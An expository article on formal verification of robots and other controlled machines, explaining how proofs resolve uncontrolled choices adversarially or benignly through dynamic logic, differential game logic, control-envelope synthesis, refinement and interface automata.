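# Adversarial and benign models of uncontrolled choices in AI safety proofs

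## Uncontrolled choices and what a safety proof says about them

A safety proof for an AI system, a robot or any other computer-controlled machine is a mathematical argument that the machine never reaches a bad state. The argument is about a model, which has to include things the machine does not control, such as the people nearby, the errors in its sensors and the grip of the floor. Such a model contains many uncontrolled choices, which are points where several things can happen next and the machine does not decide which. A proof can treat these choices as hostile, as helpful, as moves by agents with their own goals, or as matters of chance. The resulting theorems differ so much that "verified" means little unless the reader knows which treatment the proof used.

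Take a wheeled robot driving down a corridor while a person walks towards it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, modelled robots of this kind and proved safety properties of them with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The robot's controller picks the acceleration and the steering. It does not pick any of the following:

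- How the person moves. An obstacle in the model may take any direction and any speed up to a bound V, and in one version it may change course at any moment.
- What the sensors report. The measured position may lie up to a distance Δp from the true one, and the measured speed may be off by up to Δv.
- How well the wheels respond. On a slippery patch they may deliver only a fraction of the braking that the controller ordered.
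- When the controller runs next. The only certainty is that no more than ε seconds will pass.
- How the hardware rounds. A processor stores numbers to finitely many digits. The models calculate with exact real numbers, so this choice does not appear in them at all.

### Nondeterminism and randomness

The model represents each of these except rounding as a range of possible values. A model is nondeterministic if it lists several possible next steps without giving them probabilities. Here, the model assigns the person in the corridor an arbitrary velocity and then discards any case in which the speed exceeds V. It does not assume that people usually walk slowly or rarely turn round.

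An arbitrary choice differs from a random one. A repeated nondeterministic choice between heads and tails may come up heads for ever, whereas a fair coin tossed repeatedly will, with probability one, eventually come up tails. Apt and Olderog (2023), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, describe a 1973 manuscript in which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra tried to rule out such endless repetition by requiring a program to select among its options in "fair random order". A day later Dijkstra called this a mistake, because proofs that a program terminates would have had to rely on the fairness of the selection, which was too tricky.

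The same caution runs through the robot models. Mitsch and colleagues describe sensor error by an interval and assume nothing about how errors spread within it. An engineer who fills in a bound that holds only with some probability gets a probability of safety back, and no longer a guarantee. (Models with explicit probabilities are the subject of a later section.)

Nondeterminism can also arise because a model leaves out information, even when the outcome in the world is settled. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, gives the example of a model that records only whether a whole number is negative, zero or positive. Adding 1 to a negative number then has two possible results, negative or zero, because the model doesn't record which negative number it was.

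### Every run or some run

Besides listing the options, a theorem must specify whether the property has to hold for all of them or for at least one. Both approaches are well established in computer science.

Robert Floyd's *Nondeterministic Algorithms* (1967) uses a benign model. Floyd added to ordinary flowcharts an instruction, choice(t), that returns some whole number from 1 to t, and marked each end point as a success or a failure. One example is the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The program goes through the columns, calls choice(8) to pick a row in each, and fails as soon as two queens clash. Of the 16,777,216 ways to make the eight choices, only 92 solve the puzzle, but the program is still correct because only the successes count.

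Computers can't make lucky choices, so Floyd also showed how to convert such a program mechanically into one that backtracks, returning to an earlier choice after each failure and trying another option. Floyd (1989) gives another way to picture the idea in *Nondeterministic Machines*, an unpublished draft. A deterministic program can compute "with help" whatever a nondeterministic program can compute, where the help is an extra input that specifies the right choice at every step.

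Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, set the opposite standard. A guarded command is a piece of program with a condition in front of it, and when several conditions hold at once the machine may execute any of the corresponding pieces. Dijkstra's program for the larger of two numbers reads:

if x ≥ y → m := x ▯ y ≥ x → m := y fi

When x equals y, both options are open, and both give the right answer. To reason about such programs Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition, wp(S, R). It is the broadest condition on the starting state under which the program S is guaranteed to finish with R true. For a choice among commands S₁ to Sₙ with conditions B₁ to Bₙ, the definition is

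wp(IF, R) = (B₁ or … or Bₙ) and (B₁ ⇒ wp(S₁, R)) and … and (Bₙ ⇒ wp(Sₙ, R)).

The first bracket requires at least one open option, because otherwise the program aborts. The rest requires every open option to lead to R.

A program with a small error can fail one standard and still meet the other. Suppose a programmer mistakenly replaces the second condition, y ≥ x, with one that is always true. With x = 5 and y = 3, the machine may now take the second option and report 3 as the maximum. The weakest precondition narrows from "any starting state" to "y is at least x". By Floyd's standard the program is still correct, because from every starting state some run finds the maximum.

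Later writers called the adversarial reading demonic and the benign reading angelic. Under demonic resolution, a proof must cover every option. A contributor to the commemoration *Edsger W. Dijkstra* (2021) explains that the name fits because the proof rules out all the choices a malicious demon might make. Under angelic resolution, one good option is enough.

Apt and Olderog admit that Dijkstra's choice of the harsher reading looks flawed at first sight, since it adds possible runs to a program and then requires all of them to work. Their best justification comes from parallel programs. When two processes share memory, a scheduler outside the program determines the order of their steps, and a program that works under only one order is broken. Mamouras extends the point to sensor readings and to human users, who "may choose to behave as an adversary". *Angelic Processes* (2015) also mentions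 a contractual reason. A specification with open choices leaves the developer free to build any of the options, so every option has to be acceptable to the user.

Floyd's queens program is a useful test for the generous reading, which assumes that uncontrolled choices will be helpful. In the program, a backtracking search finds the helpful choices, which is possible because software can undo a bad placement. A robot that has hit someone cannot return to the last junction and try the other option, and nobody gives the person in the corridor a list of helpful moves.

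### The box and the diamond

Dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, has a formula for each reading. The box formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α, and the diamond formula ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one. Mitsch and colleagues use an extension, differential dynamic logic, in which α may also include physical motion described by differential equations.

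Consider

x = 2 → [y := x ∪ y := x + x] y > 0.

The symbol ∪ is a nondeterministic choice between two assignments. If x starts at 2, the left option sets y to 2 and the right option sets it to 4. Both are positive, so the formula is true. If the final condition is y > 3 instead, the box formula is false because the left option fails the condition, while the same formula with a diamond is true because the right option meets it. With y > 5, both formulas are false.

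The box is slightly weaker than Dijkstra's weakest precondition, which counts a run that never ends as a failure. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* defines [α]P to require only that P holds whenever α terminates, so a run that never ends cannot violate it.

### Four claims about one encounter

Two parties make choices in the corridor, and a proof can model each party's choices as adversarial or benign. In a simplified version with one choice each, the controller brakes or drives on, and the person waits or steps into the robot's path. They collide only if the controller drives on and the person steps out.

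| Controller's choice | Person's choice | The claim, and whether it holds here | What it would tell a safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | every | No combination leads to a collision. False. | Any controller that keeps to the permitted actions is safe, whatever people do. |
| some | every | The controller has an action that avoids a collision whatever the person does. True: brake. | A safe controller is possible. Whether the installed one picks the safe action is still open. |
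| every | some | Whatever the controller does, the person can avoid a collision. True: wait. | The robot always leaves people a way out. Safety depends on their taking it. |
| some | some | At least one combination avoids a collision. True. | Safety is not impossible. Nothing follows about what will happen. |

In the two mixed rows, it also matters who moves first, so the logics in the next section treat alternating choices as a game.

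The first claim is false here only because the controller may drive on at any time. Mitsch and colleagues repair this by letting the robot accelerate only when the gap to the obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power and A its maximum acceleration. The first term is the robot's braking distance and the second is the ground the person can cover in the meantime. The remainder allows for up to ε seconds of acceleration before the controller runs again. For a robot at 1 metre per second, with A and b both at 1 metre per second squared and ε at 0.05 seconds, the formula demands 0.60 metres if obstacles stand still and 1.70 metres if they may approach at 1 metre per second. (The paper's own table for moving obstacles repeats the distances for stationary ones, so the second figure has to come from the formula.) Most of the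 difference is the price of assuming that the person may head straight for the robot at full speed.

With that condition in place, the paper proves a box formula over all the robot's permitted actions and all the obstacle's movements. Because the theorem covers every permitted action, it applies to a whole family of controllers, and a later improvement to the software need not require a new proof. The property inside the box is "if the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle is greater than zero", which the paper calls passive safety. Plain freedom from collisions would be unprovable, since a person can always walk into a parked robot. Resolving the obstacle's choices adversarially therefore led to a weaker property, which permits a robot to stop where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid it.

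The remedy, passive friendly safety, has the form of the third row. After every run of the robot, once it has stopped, there must be some run of the obstacle in which the obstacle also stops without a collision. The first obstacle model could change velocity instantly, so it could always avoid a collision by stopping at once. The authors replaced it with one that has to accelerate or brake to change its speed. Giving the obstacle more options makes an "every" claim harder to prove and a "some" claim easier, so a model that is conservative for an "every" claim can be too permissive for a "some" claim.

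The paper also contains an example of the fourth row. One theorem establishes that the robot can get across an intersection that another vehicle is crossing, and its formula is a single diamond around the whole model. The diamond ranges over the accelerations of both the robot and the other vehicle, so strictly the theorem shows that some cooperative pair of choices gets the robot across. The paper points out that such proofs do not guarantee that the robot will make the right decisions. For a robot that must reach a waypoint on an empty lane before a deadline, the paper proves the box and the diamond together.

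Mamouras covers the second row. In this work, a formula is true when one side has a strategy that works whatever the other side does. The proof system also produces the text of a program that carries out the strategy, so proving that a safe controller is possible also provides one.

### Where the proof sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the corridor robot, the main claim might be that it will not injure anyone in a particular hospital. Nobody can prove that claim in a theorem prover, so the safety case breaks it into smaller ones. The passive-safety theorem supports the smaller claim that the robot is never moving at the moment of contact, as long as the real robot and the real people behave as the model assumes.

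The other claims need other kinds of evidence. One is that nobody in the hospital, including porters with trolleys, moves faster than V. Another is that the brakes deliver at least b on the wettest floor the robot will meet. A third is that the installed software does what the modelled controller does. The last, that contact with a stationary robot is tolerable, is a judgement about harm, not a matter of logic.

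Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification covers every run of a model but cannot show that the model is realistic, while tests use the real robot but cover only the situations someone thought to try. They suggest taking the bounds from component specifications or measurements, and they describe how to turn the proved conditions into monitors that check the robot as it drives. For the software, they cite separate work that verified a C program against the specification of the same avoidance algorithm.

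How a proof resolves the uncontrolled choices also determines what the rest of the safety case has to justify. If the proof treats the person's choice as adversarial, the engineer has to defend the number V, but if it treats the choice as benign, the engineer has to defend the prediction that people will see the way out and take it, which is usually much harder to support with evidence.

### Angel and Demon

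Logics of games often call their two players Angel and Demon, but the names don't always mean that Angel is good and Demon is bad. For Mamouras, the angel is "the agent that represents our interests", whereas the tutorial *Categories and all that* (2014) introduces Angel and Demon simply as two players who take turns, each with certain choices to make. In differential game logic, the setting of the next section, a modeller may give the obstacle's moves to Angel and the robot's to Demon, and then prove that Demon can keep everyone safe. The only reliable way to tell which player is on the side of safety is to look at what each is trying to achieve.

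## Hybrid games: giving each choice to a player

A hybrid system is a model in which some quantities change in jumps and others change smoothly. When the corridor robot's controller switches from driving to braking, the acceleration jumps to a new value. Between such decisions, the position and speed follow differential equations. Computer-controlled trains, aircraft and chemical reactors can all be modeled this way. In the program notation of the previous section, x′ = v means that x changes at rate v for some length of time, and x′ = v & Q lets this motion continue only while Q holds.

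The choices in a hybrid program are which branch of α ∪ β to run, how many times to repeat α∗, and how long to follow a differential equation. *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems & Games* (Platzer, 2013) points out that in differential dynamic logic, the modality around the program resolves all of these choices in the same direction. That is too coarse when the controller makes some of the choices and somebody else makes the others. One example in the notes is a cart that two parties push at once, each contributing an acceleration of 1 or −1. A hybrid system model of the cart includes both choices but can't record who makes each one.

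### Operators and owners

*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2015) sets out in full a logic that assigns every choice to one of two players, Angel or Demon. By default, all choices belong to Angel. A single new operator, the dual αᵈ, swaps the players' roles while α is played, like turning a chessboard around mid-game.

The diamond and the box now refer to strategies. ⟨α⟩P is true in a state if Angel has a winning strategy there, which is a rule for her choices that makes P true at the end whatever Demon does. [α]P is true if Demon has a strategy that makes P true whatever Angel does. Both formulas describe the same game, and each choice belongs to the same player in both.

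| Game | What happens | Who decides | Who can lose on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := e (assignment) | x takes the value of e | Nobody, as there is nothing to choose | Nobody |
| ?Q (test) | Play goes on unchanged if Q holds | Nobody | Angel, if Q is false |
| α ∪ β (choice) | Play continues with α or with β | Angel | Nobody, until α or β begins |
| α; β (sequence) | α comes first, then β | The owners of the choices inside α and β | Whoever gets stuck inside α or β |
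| α∗ (repetition) | α runs any finite number of times, possibly none | Angel, after each round; she must stop eventually | Whoever gets stuck inside α |
| x′ = e & Q (differential equation) | x follows the equation while Q holds | Angel, who picks the duration | Angel, if Q is false at the start |
| αᵈ (dual) | α with the roles swapped | Demon makes Angel's choices, and Angel makes Demon's | Demon where Angel would have lost, and the reverse |

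The abbreviation α ∩ β means that Demon chooses between α and β, and α× means that α repeats and Demon controls the repetition. Both are defined using the dual. For example, α ∩ β is short for (αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ, where the outer dual gives the choice to Demon and the inner duals restore the original roles inside α and β.

Tests need the most care. A failed test discards the run in an ordinary hybrid system, but in a hybrid game the player who had to pass it has broken the rules and loses at once, regardless of whether that player's goal has been met. Passing a test does not win the game. A modeller can therefore use tests to keep each player within physical limits, provided that the right player has to pass them. Suppose that Demon is a car's controller and picks an acceleration a, and that the test ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) follows outside the dual, so that Angel has to pass it. Demon can then pick a physically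 impossible acceleration, which makes Angel fail the test, and Demon wins the safety game before the car moves.

An example in *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) has a subtler version of this problem. Angel drives a car from a standstill to a goal g and must stop there without overshooting. Demon chooses how long to wait, up to T, before the controller runs again. After each cycle Angel must pass the test ?(x ≤ g), and then Demon must pass a dual test that more than half of T has gone by. The second test keeps Demon from stalling the car with ever shorter cycles. Demon's test comes after Angel's so that Demon still wins if the car overshoots early in a cycle.

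Bohrer and Platzer chose this kind of goal because they consider it immune to trivial solutions, but the formula as printed has one. The model does not let the car roll backwards. If Angel orders braking while the car is standing still, no time can pass, so Demon fails his test and Angel wins with the car still at the start. The paper's proof does not exploit this. It works out how fast the car may and must go at each position, which is a real driving strategy. Still, a reader who saw only the theorem could not tell that the car ever arrives. (Vacuous proofs have a section of their own further on.)

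### Winning regions

Platzer defines the meaning of a game by its winning regions. Let A(α, X) be the set of states from which Angel can force α to end in the set X, and let D(α, X) be the same for Demon. For a choice,

A(α ∪ β, X) = A(α, X) ∪ A(β, X)

D(α ∪ β, X) = D(α, X) ∩ D(β, X).

On the left, ∪ is a move in a game, and on the right it is the union of two sets. Angel picks the branch, so she needs only one that she can win, while Demon has to be able to win both.

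For a sequence, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

A(α; β, X) = A(α, A(β, X)).

Angel wins if she can steer α into a state from which she can win β. The same equation holds for D. For the dual, with S as the set of all states,

A(αᵈ, X) = S ∖ A(α, S ∖ X).

In αᵈ, Demon makes the choices that Angel makes in α. Angel therefore wins αᵈ from exactly those states where Demon cannot force the game to end outside X.

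Repetition is harder because the number of rounds isn't fixed. A(α∗, X) is the smallest set Z that contains X and every state from which Angel can force one round of α to end in Z. D(α∗, X) is the largest set Z inside X from which Demon can force one round of α to end in Z. Angel may stop after any round, so Demon must ensure that every round ends in X. A safety proof requires finding this second set, because the defending player can keep the game inside it for as long as the opponent likes.

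A computer cannot, in general, find these regions by adding one round at a time. In one of Platzer's examples, Angel wants to make x at least 0 and less than 1. In each round she may subtract 1 from x, or add 1 and then let Demon increase x by as much as he likes. She can win from any starting value by adding until x is no longer negative, then subtracting until it is below 1. But if x starts at −0.5, nobody can say in advance how many rounds she will need, because Demon decides how far x rises. Platzer shows that for some hybrid games, this computation would have to continue far beyond a simple infinite sequence of steps. Proofs instead rely on someone guessing a suitable region and checking that it works.

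That guess used to come from a human expert. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) instead used GPT-5 to propose proof scripts, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X checked. After each failure, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. It proved all five of their hard case studies, none of which the prover's own automation could solve. One of them, about coolant in a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. The model proved only two of the five when it was given a list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because the prover checks every step.

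One of the five is a good example of a region that a player can defend. A forest department, playing Angel, wants to keep a prey species and a predator species above minimum numbers. It can add animals whenever funding arrives, but Demon decides how long each wait for funding lasts and how many rounds there are. The populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard predator-prey model with a balance point where both numbers stay constant. The department wins by topping up both species to exactly that point, after which the length of the wait makes no difference. It cannot remove animals, so the region to defend is the set of states in which neither species is above its balance level or below its minimum.

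### Determinacy

The axiom that links the two players is

[α]P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P.

Demon can force P exactly when Angel cannot force its opposite. For a program without duals, this means that every run is good if and only if no run is bad. For games, it is a theorem that the players cannot both have winning strategies for opposite goals and that one of them always has one. An engineer therefore learns more from a failed safety claim in a game than in a single-player model, where the failure shows only that a bad run exists. If the controller in a game has no winning strategy from some state, the opponent has a strategy that causes a violation from there whatever the controller does.

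The second half would be false if play could go on for ever. Consider

⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)∗⟩ x = 0.

Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in each round, and Angel decides whether to play another. Angel wins if x is 0 when play stops. Demon can always pick 1, and Angel can always ask for another round, so neither would have a winning strategy if play could continue forever. Because Angel must eventually stop, Demon wins unless x is 0 at the start, in which case Angel wins by playing no rounds.

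The axiom also depends on the two goals being exact opposites. That is a strong assumption for, say, two pilots who both want to avoid a collision. A later section describes *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025), which drops it.

### A robot that must not touch zero

A robot on a line starts somewhere other than 0, where there is an obstacle. Its controller picks a direction once, and then the robot moves for an unknown length of time. The claim is that it can avoid the obstacle:

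x ≠ 0 → [(v := 1 ∪ v := −1)ᵈ; x′ = v] x ≠ 0.

The controller is Demon, because the formula is a box and the dual gives him the choice of v. Angel picks the duration t. After t seconds the robot is at x + vt, and Demon needs this to differ from 0 for every t that Angel might pick. Setting v to 1 achieves this exactly when x > 0, and setting v to −1 achieves it exactly when x < 0. In both cases the robot drives away from the obstacle. Demon chooses v, so he needs only one of the two values to work, and his winning region is the union of x > 0 and x < 0. That is every state with x ≠ 0, so the formula is valid.

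Without the dual, Angel rather than Demon chooses v, and the union becomes an intersection. No number is both positive and negative, so Demon's winning region is empty and the formula is false from every starting point that satisfies the assumption. For example, if the robot starts at 3, Angel sends it left and stops the clock after three seconds.

Putting the dual in the wrong place is also a mistake. If it covers the whole program, Demon also controls time, and he can win by choosing a duration of zero, which makes the formula valid but worthless. If a player does not control time, Platzer advises giving that control to the opponent, even if neither of them really has it, since there is no reason to expect time to help the player.

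Because control passes between the players only once here, ordinary differential dynamic logic can state the same claim by stacking modalities: x ≠ 0 → ⟨v := 1 ∪ v := −1⟩[x′ = v] x ≠ 0. But a stack has a fixed number of modalities, while a loop in which the players take turns can run for any number of rounds. Platzer proved that the game logic can express properties that the ordinary logic cannot. In *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2025) showed that the two logics can express the same properties if the players may choose only rational numbers.

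### Who moves first

Suppose that the controller of the cart wants to cancel the other party's push. The controller picks u and the other party picks d, each from −1 and 1, and the goal is u + d = 0. (The variable d has nothing to do with the dual sign.) With Demon as the controller again, there are two possible games:

[(d := 1 ∪ d := −1); (u := 1 ∪ u := −1)ᵈ] u + d = 0

[(u := 1 ∪ u := −1)ᵈ; (d := 1 ∪ d := −1)] u + d = 0.

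In the first, the controller sees d and picks the opposite, so the formula is always true. In the second, the opponent sees u and copies it, so the formula is always false.

If neither player sees the other's choice, neither has a deterministic winning strategy, because any fixed value of u or d loses to one of the two values of the other. Platzer's determinacy theorem does not apply here, since it covers games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. A controller that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time. If it can keep trying, it eventually succeeds with probability one, and *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) shows that players with limited information generally need to randomise to reach a goal with probability one. Eventual success is not enough for a safety property, because the first failure may already have hurt someone.

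The order can matter just as much when moves take effect gradually. Platzer describes two robots on a line, WALL·E and EVE, that start at the same speed and at most one unit apart. In each round WALL·E chooses to accelerate at 1 or −1, and then EVE chooses between the same two values. WALL·E decides how long the round lasts, up to one time unit, and whether to play another. EVE wants to be within one unit of WALL·E when the game ends. She wins by copying WALL·E's choice each round, which keeps the gap constant.

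Platzer remarks that the analysis is more difficult if EVE has to choose first. In fact, she then loses within two rounds. In the first round, WALL·E makes the opposite choice to hers for a full time unit, which shifts the gap by 1 and leaves a speed difference of 2. In the second, WALL·E copies her choice, and the gap shifts by another 2 in the same direction. The robots started within one unit of each other, so the total shift of 3 leaves them at least two units apart.

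In Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015), both players feed inputs into the differential equation at every instant, but Angel still knows Demon's current input when she chooses her own.

In the corridor, the person may turn at any moment, but the controller runs only at intervals, so a cautious model lets the person move after the robot has committed to an action.

### Perfect information

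Differential game logic assumes perfect information. When it is a player's turn, that player knows the exact value of every variable and every move so far.

For an opponent, this means knowing the robot's exact position, speed and latest decision. A real pedestrian knows much less, but a safety theorem proved under this assumption still holds, since a strategy that works against every possible move also works against moves made with less information. However, some robots may fail the proof even though no real opponent could exploit their weakness.

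For the controller, the same assumption means perfect sensors, which can make the theorem too optimistic. The robot that avoids 0 has to know the sign of x. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by up to Δ and shows 0. The robot may be at Δ/2 or −Δ/2, and whichever way it drives, it will hit the obstacle in one of these cases. The theorem is still true, but no controller with this sensor can carry out the strategy.

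Adding the sensor to the model does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose Angel chooses a reading y and must pass the test ?(|y − x| ≤ Δ) before Demon picks v. The formula is still valid because Demon can choose v based on x instead of y.

The forest department has a similar problem because its strategy requires an exact count of the animals. If the department misses the balance point slightly, the two populations start to cycle around that point. Demon can end the wait when one population is above its balance level, and the department then cannot restore the balance because it cannot remove animals. Some other strategy might tolerate counting errors, but this proof does not provide one.

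*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* describes games in which a controller with partial information plays against an opponent who sees everything. These games are a better match for digital sensors of finite precision, but they are much harder to analyse, and differential game logic does not cover them directly.

### A proof for every controller or for some controller

A simpler remedy is to replace the controller's choice with a fixed rule in the program: if y > 0 then v := 1, else v := −1. The rule uses only the reading, so the controller can no longer use x. All the remaining choices belong to the opponent, so the formula is an ordinary box. The proof now fails for starting points very close to 0, as it should, and succeeds if |x| is greater than Δ, because the reading then has the right sign.

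Ordinary hybrid-systems proofs of safety, such as the corridor theorem, assume that every choice is made against the safety property, including any choice the model leaves to the controller. In a game proof, the controller makes its own choices, and the theorem establishes only that some way of making them is safe. A safety case that relies on a game proof therefore needs a further argument that the installed software follows a winning strategy and has the information to do so. Bohrer and Platzer supply part of this argument with a constructive version of the logic, in which a proof is also a program that carries out the strategy. Control envelopes, covered in the next section, provide a family of such strategies.

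The two kinds of proof also differ in how their results combine. If every run of a program satisfies P and every run satisfies Q, then every run satisfies both, so an engineer can prove P and Q separately and combine the results. Game theorems cannot be combined this way, because each may rely on a different strategy. Platzer's example is a team of football-playing robots that has one strategy for a strong defence and another for a strong attack, but cannot play both at once. Similarly, Bohrer and Platzer's car can stay safe by never leaving the start, and it can reach its goal by accelerating all the way, but these two results do not show that it can reach its goal safely. To prove that, an engineer has to put both requirements into a single game and find one strategy that meets them.

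## When a choice may be resolved in the system's favour

A proof may resolve a choice in the system's favour if whoever will make that choice in practice wants the system to be safe and can pick the safe option. The model alone does not show whether this is true, because a branch in a program could represent a decision the designer will make next week or the behaviour of a software library that nobody on the project has read.

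### Choices the designer has yet to make

Unfinished designs are the easiest case, because the designer can write the favourable option into the product. In *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, a programmer marks missing code with a special operator and the computer looks for a safe run. If no safe run exists, the program is wrong however the programmer fills the gaps. Otherwise, the programmer may be able to use the safe run to work out what to write.

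*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of design for controllers of physical systems. Its main example is a train at position p with speed v, which must stay short of a point e, the end of the track that the rail network's scheduler has cleared for it. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. The engineer writes down this much and leaves blanks for the CESAR algorithm to fill in with a starting condition and a guard for each action, which is the condition under which the controller may take that action.

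It begins by looking for the states from which a perfect controller could keep the train safe for ever. In the game notation of the previous section, these are the states where

[((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)∗] e − p > 0

is true, with "plant" standing for up to T seconds of motion. Demon chooses the action and wants the train to stay short of e, so he takes the controller's part. The loop prevents CESAR from solving this game directly. It therefore substitutes a simpler game that is at least as hard for Demon, in which he must brake at once and keep braking. The solution is e − p > v²/2B, which means that the train must have more than its braking distance left. Restricting Demon could have excluded some states that a cleverer controller could save, but here it excludes none, because a train that braking cannot save is beyond saving.

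An action is then permissible if one cycle of it leaves the train inside this region. Braking always qualifies. Acceleration needs the guard G:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first two terms are the distance covered during one cycle of acceleration, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. For a train at 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the braking distance is 200 metres and the guard requires about 230.4 metres. The controller has to brake when the remaining distance is between those two values.

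With the blanks filled, the theorem about the train is

e − p > v²/2B → [(((?G; a := A) ∪ a := −B); plant)∗] e − p > 0.

Replacing ∩ with ∪ gives the choice of action to Angel, who tries to make the train overrun. CESAR worked out the guards by assuming that this choice would be made in the system's favour. With those guards in place, the choice is safe even when an adversary makes it.

The result is a control envelope, a description of all the actions a controller may take in each state. A railway can install any controller, such as one that saves fuel, and have a monitor check each command against the guards. Kabra and colleagues also cite work that puts machine-learned controllers inside verified envelopes. An envelope must always permit at least one action, because one that forbade everything would be trivially safe but useless.

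The designer may resolve a choice in the system's favour only if the controller will really have that choice. In another of the CESAR models, a robot drives along a corridor at speed V and must turn into a side corridor of width 2R before it reaches a dead end. The robot can plan when to turn, but the environment may delay the controller's next run by up to T seconds. CESAR therefore counts the first corridor as safe only if VT < 2R, so that the robot cannot drive past the whole opening between two runs of its controller.

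CESAR produced envelopes for eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed all of them. For six, Kabra and colleagues also showed that no more permissive envelope exists, though they did those optimality tests by hand.

A constructive game proof comes with a strategy that a designer can build into the product. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) replaces each of the winning player's choices with the move that the strategy prescribes, and proves that the resulting hybrid system has the same property. For the cart that two parties push, the second party's choice becomes an instruction to push the opposite way from the first, so no choice is left to be resolved in the system's favour.

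### Envelopes for games

CESAR handles only models in which a controller picks from a list of actions at regular intervals and no opponent takes turns. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to hybrid games in general. In one of its models, the car ahead on a highway may brake suddenly. In another, a surgical robot's controller may choose any non-negative damping factor. Angel plays the controller in this paper, a role Demon had in CESAR's games.

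The new method gives each point in the game a condition under which Angel is known to be able to win from there. Together, these conditions form a subvalue map. Angel may make any move that leads to a state where the next condition holds. This keeps her in states she could win from, but she can still get stuck.

Suppose that Angel has to keep x above 0. In each round she either adds a to v as many times as she likes, or lowers v by 1 and picks a new a. Demon then lets x change at rate v for as long as he likes. If x is 1 and both v and a are 0, the first option is safe because v stays at 0, while the second lets Demon drive x below zero. Now take a map whose condition for the first option is simply "false". It is still a correct subvalue map, since it never lists a losing state as a winning one, but it forbids both options. Angel has a winning strategy and no permitted move. (The paper's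 own version of the example starts at x = 0, where she has already lost.)

Kabra and colleagues require maps to be inductive, which means that Angel can always win by continuing to follow the map's permissions. To model a monitor at work, they give all of Angel's choices to Demon, who must keep to the permissions, and check before each choice that some permitted move exists. They prove that every inductive map passes this test, so the guarantee covers an untrusted controller that always picks the worst permitted action.

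Giving the controller more choices can also make a model less realistic. In a new version of the train problem, the controller chooses when to step in. It could then stop time from advancing by stepping in infinitely often, so the model makes it lose unless at least one unit of time passes in each round. The controller can still react without delay, so the envelope is only suitable for hardware fast enough that its delay doesn't matter.

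The new method solved five problems that neither CESAR nor a rival tool called NYCS could solve, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. But NYCS solved all 25 generated problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The new method solved 17 of those and ran out of time on the rest.

### Choices left to an implementer

When a designer hands a finished specification to a supplier, the remaining choices are the supplier's, so every permitted behaviour has to be safe.

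An implementation refines a specification if the specification allows everything the implementation does. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes the implementer's job as choosing a scheduler that resolves all the nondeterminism in the specification. If every run of the specification is safe, every run of the implementation is safe too, because it is also a run of the specification. But an implementation may have no safe runs if only some of the specification's runs are safe. For example, a train specification that allows accelerating or braking at any time has a safe run, in which the train always brakes, but a controller that always accelerates is a valid refinement of it.

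Secrecy is an exception to the rule that refinement preserves what the specification guaranteed. For example, a specification may let a hospital robot pass a ward on either side, and an implementer may make it go left whenever the nearest patient is infectious. Both routes are permitted, but anyone watching the robot can now tell whether that patient is infectious. Secrecy depends on how different runs compare, so checking runs one at a time cannot establish it. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem, usually called the refinement paradox, and warns that a malicious developer can exploit the freedom in a specification to store information and alter results. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example in which an implementation lets a message sender learn about the receiver's status, although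 the specification ruled that out. A safety case that includes confidentiality needs a separate argument for it.

### Components that need a helpful environment

Designers also resolve choices favourably when they check whether two components fit together. Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, describe which messages a component accepts and sends, and in what order. Two components count as compatible if, in some environment, neither ever sends a message the other cannot accept.

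Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 4*, gives the example of a component that sends a client's messages over a channel. If the channel rejects a message, the component sends it again, and after a second rejection it reports failure. The client can only accept a report of success, so two rejections of the same message lead to an error. The component and the client are still compatible by the optimistic test, because the channel can avoid the error by never rejecting the same message twice.

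The algorithm behind the test combines the two automata and marks the error states. It then repeatedly marks every state from which the components could reach a marked state by an internal step or by sending a message, since the environment cannot prevent either, until no more states can be marked. If the initial state is marked, the components are incompatible. Otherwise the algorithm deletes the marked states, and the remaining automaton is the pair's interface. In the example, this interface no longer accepts a second rejection.

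The test does reject some pairs. Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 3* describes a client that opens a file twice in a row, although the file accepts only one such request. The client causes the error by itself, so no environment can prevent it.

*Richer Interface Automata* contrasts this optimistic school with a pessimistic one, which lets designers combine only a restricted set of components. A pessimistic test requires a pair of components to work in every environment, so it would rule out the transmitter and its client because a channel may reject a message twice.

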